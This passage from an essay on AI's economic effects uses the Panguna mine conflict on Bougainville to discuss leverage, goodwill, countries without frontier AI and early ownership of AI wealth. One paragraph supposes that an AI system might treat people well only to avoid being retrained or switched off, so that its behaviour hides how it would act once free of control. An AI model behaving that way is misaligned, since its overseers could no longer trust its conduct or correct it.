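Most of this money stayed in the country. The mining company's taxes alone supplied 16% of the national budget, according to the peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources. But less than 6% of the money went to Bougainville, where the damage was. Fewer than 1,000 of the roughly 3,500 permanent workers were Bougainvilleans.

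After trying to secede in 1975, Bougainville won a guarantee that its provincial government would receive 95% of the mine's royalties. The guarantee was worth little because royalties were a small part of what the mine paid. In negotiations over a share of AI income, what the percentage applies to therefore matters as much as its size.

In 1988 Ona's group demanded 10 billion kina in compensation, more than twice the value of everything the mine had ever sold. They also wanted half the mine's profits for landowners and the province, and local ownership of the company within five years. Regan stresses that money was only one grievance. Bougainvilleans also resented the pollution, their own newly rich elite and the arrival of thousands of workers from elsewhere in the country.

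When the company refused to pay, young landowners and mineworkers began destroying the pylons that carried its electricity from the coast. The pylons were unguarded, and serious damage to one could stop the mine. The mine closed in May 1989. According to people close to Ona, he had wanted better terms and expected it to reopen.

The Panguna mine on Bougainville has never reopened. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, estimates that the civil war killed 15,000 to 20,000 people. That is roughly one for every ten of the about 150,000 people who lived on Bougainville in 1986. Bougainville's government now wants to restart the mine for the revenue, but some groups still oppose this, and attackers assaulted staff at a mining camp there in September 2026 (The Straits Times, *Attack hits Panguna camp as Bougainville backs copper mine restart*, 2026). In November 2026 the mining company Rio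 Tinto, whose subsidiary ran Panguna, promised 250 million dollars, less than 700 dollars for each person living on Bougainville today, towards a fund for the mine's environmental and human rights impacts (Smith, *Rio Tinto to contribute $250 million to fund addressing Bougainville mine legacy*, 2026).

The landowners could stop the mine but not profit from it. The power to obstruct is most valuable as a threat, because using it destroys the income both sides want. The threat worked in 1980, when a few days of roadblocks led to a new agreement. By 1989 the landowners didn't trust the government's promises, and the government had answered sabotage with violence.

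The landowners could reach the mine because they lived on the land above the ore. They couldn't have reached Angola's offshore oil fields. Stopping an AI sector could be harder still. If a community blocked one data centre, the company could run the same models in another. It could also build data centres in deserts and protect them with automated guards.

For now, many communities have a peaceful version of this power, since they can refuse permission to build a data centre. A town can use this to bargain for money or cheaper electricity. But it works only while good sites are scarce, and it doesn't help people who live far from any site.

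### Goodwill

Goodwill, unlike the other protections, could help people who had nothing to bargain with. A little might be enough if supporting everyone were cheap. The extension of the vote to women is some evidence that people with power don't always have to be frightened into sharing it.

It is hard to tell who has goodwill. An AI company that pays for public services while voters can still tax it or break it up might be generous or just careful. Britain's rulers could likewise have looked generous in a year of riots. An owner who means to share could show it by giving away shares now, in a form that nobody can take back, which is stronger evidence than a pledge to give them away later.

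The same problem arises with AI systems designed to value people. If people can retrain a system or switch it off, it might treat them well because it values them or to avoid being retrained or switched off. Its behaviour therefore can't fully show how it would act once people had lost control of it. Researchers would have to understand what inside the system was producing the behaviour.

Unlike a generous human owner, an AI system that reliably cared about people would not die and leave everything to less generous heirs. But whoever controlled its training could still change what it cared about. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with faster institutions. These could be useful even before anyone solves the larger problem, because people can compare what a delegate does with what they asked for. This becomes harder as the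 delegate's work becomes more difficult to follow.

### Countries without frontier AI

Most people can't vote in any country that is likely to own much of the AI sector. Leicht's 2026 essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery* counts 193 countries without a company that develops frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. If Americans lost their jobs to AI, they could vote to tax the companies responsible. Italians or Kenyans might also lose their jobs, because foreign competitors could use AI to undercut their employers, but they couldn't vote for that tax.

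Leicht points out that the United States has already limited access to its best models. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a list of organisations in the United States, and the US government intervened when the company wanted to expand the list. By late May a few American firms had a two-month head start. An executive order in June called for the government to see new frontier models up to 30 days before their release. That month the government also used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, cutting off access to Claude Fable 5 around the world. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

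A few weeks without one model does little lasting harm. The harm would be greater if delays became routine and AI did much of a country's work. Leicht thinks the harm from even a permanent two-month lag could add up, especially in fields such as finance and cyber defence, where success depends on having better AI than an opponent.

Leicht argues that it would backfire for a country to build its own AI and protect it from foreign competition. The domestic AI would be worse, because the leading companies have more money, chips and talent, and use their models to build better ones. Firms that had to use it would fall behind foreign rivals, so the government would have to protect them as well, and then the firms that bought from them. South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries successfully, but they planned to return to world markets and were growing faster than the countries they wanted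 to catch up with. A country that protected itself from frontier AI would probably grow more slowly than the leaders, so returning would become more painful every year.

Leicht accepts that people in such a country could live well by today's standards, and that their incomes might keep growing. The loss would be in relative wealth and power. That concession makes self-sufficiency look better than Leicht allows, at least for people worried about the commitment problem. A government that still relied on its citizens' work would have more reason to listen to them. But the country might be too weak to resist richer ones, and its security would then depend on their goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar danger for the world as a whole. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have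 the least influence.

Leicht would rather have countries trade for access. They could offer American companies sites, electricity, funding and political support for data centres, in return for exclusive use of the AI that runs there. The United States would find it hard to break such a deal, because it would lose computing capacity it had already paid for. Countries that host American military bases or supply key exports might not need to build anything. Others could specialise in things AI companies can't easily replace, such as the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines, South Korea's memory chips or Taiwan's processors. Germany, Italy and Japan could make the robots and other physical goods that AI designs.

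A host government would have the same kind of leverage that the landowners had at Panguna, but it could write its terms into a contract before construction began. The leverage would shrink as the chips aged, unless the company kept needing new ones in the same place. Leicht agrees that none of these positions is permanent and sees each as a way to earn resources for the next.

Access to AI also doesn't guarantee an income. If AI could do nearly all work, firms in Italy might use it to make excellent products while employing hardly any Italians. A country with good sites should therefore ask for part of the income as well as access. Its citizens would then have to make sure their government passed the money on, which is where the arrangement at Panguna failed.

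Leicht writes mainly for countries that are already fairly rich, and says that low- and middle-income countries have fewer options. A poor country with no chip industry, spare electricity or foreign bases has little to trade. It would depend on foreign courts to protect any shares in AI companies that it could afford. Its people may have to rely on goodwill more than anyone else does.

### What has to come first

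Voters don't have to settle the size of an AI dividend now, because a government that still answers to them can raise it later. They have less time to secure anything that those in power would grant only while they still need people.

Control of automated police and soldiers is probably the most urgent case. A legislature can decide whose orders the machines may accept, and who may inspect them, before a government has enough of them to ignore the legislature. Kulveit and colleagues also propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI systems may own. They expect such laws to be mostly stopgaps, since the more a rule costs, the more reason companies and governments have to get around it. A rule about who commands the police may last longer than a rule that slows every company, because it reduces output less.

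Ownership is easier to secure while AI companies still need permits, land, workers and public support. Early ownership doesn't remove the commitment problem, since a later government could confiscate the shares. Confiscation would be harder if every adult held some shares, if independent institutions in several countries kept the records, and if it required the cooperation of many officials who owned shares themselves. Norway's fund has some of this protection because it invests abroad.

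People under dictatorships may have the least time, because their rulers might soon be able to do without their taxes, their work and their service as soldiers.
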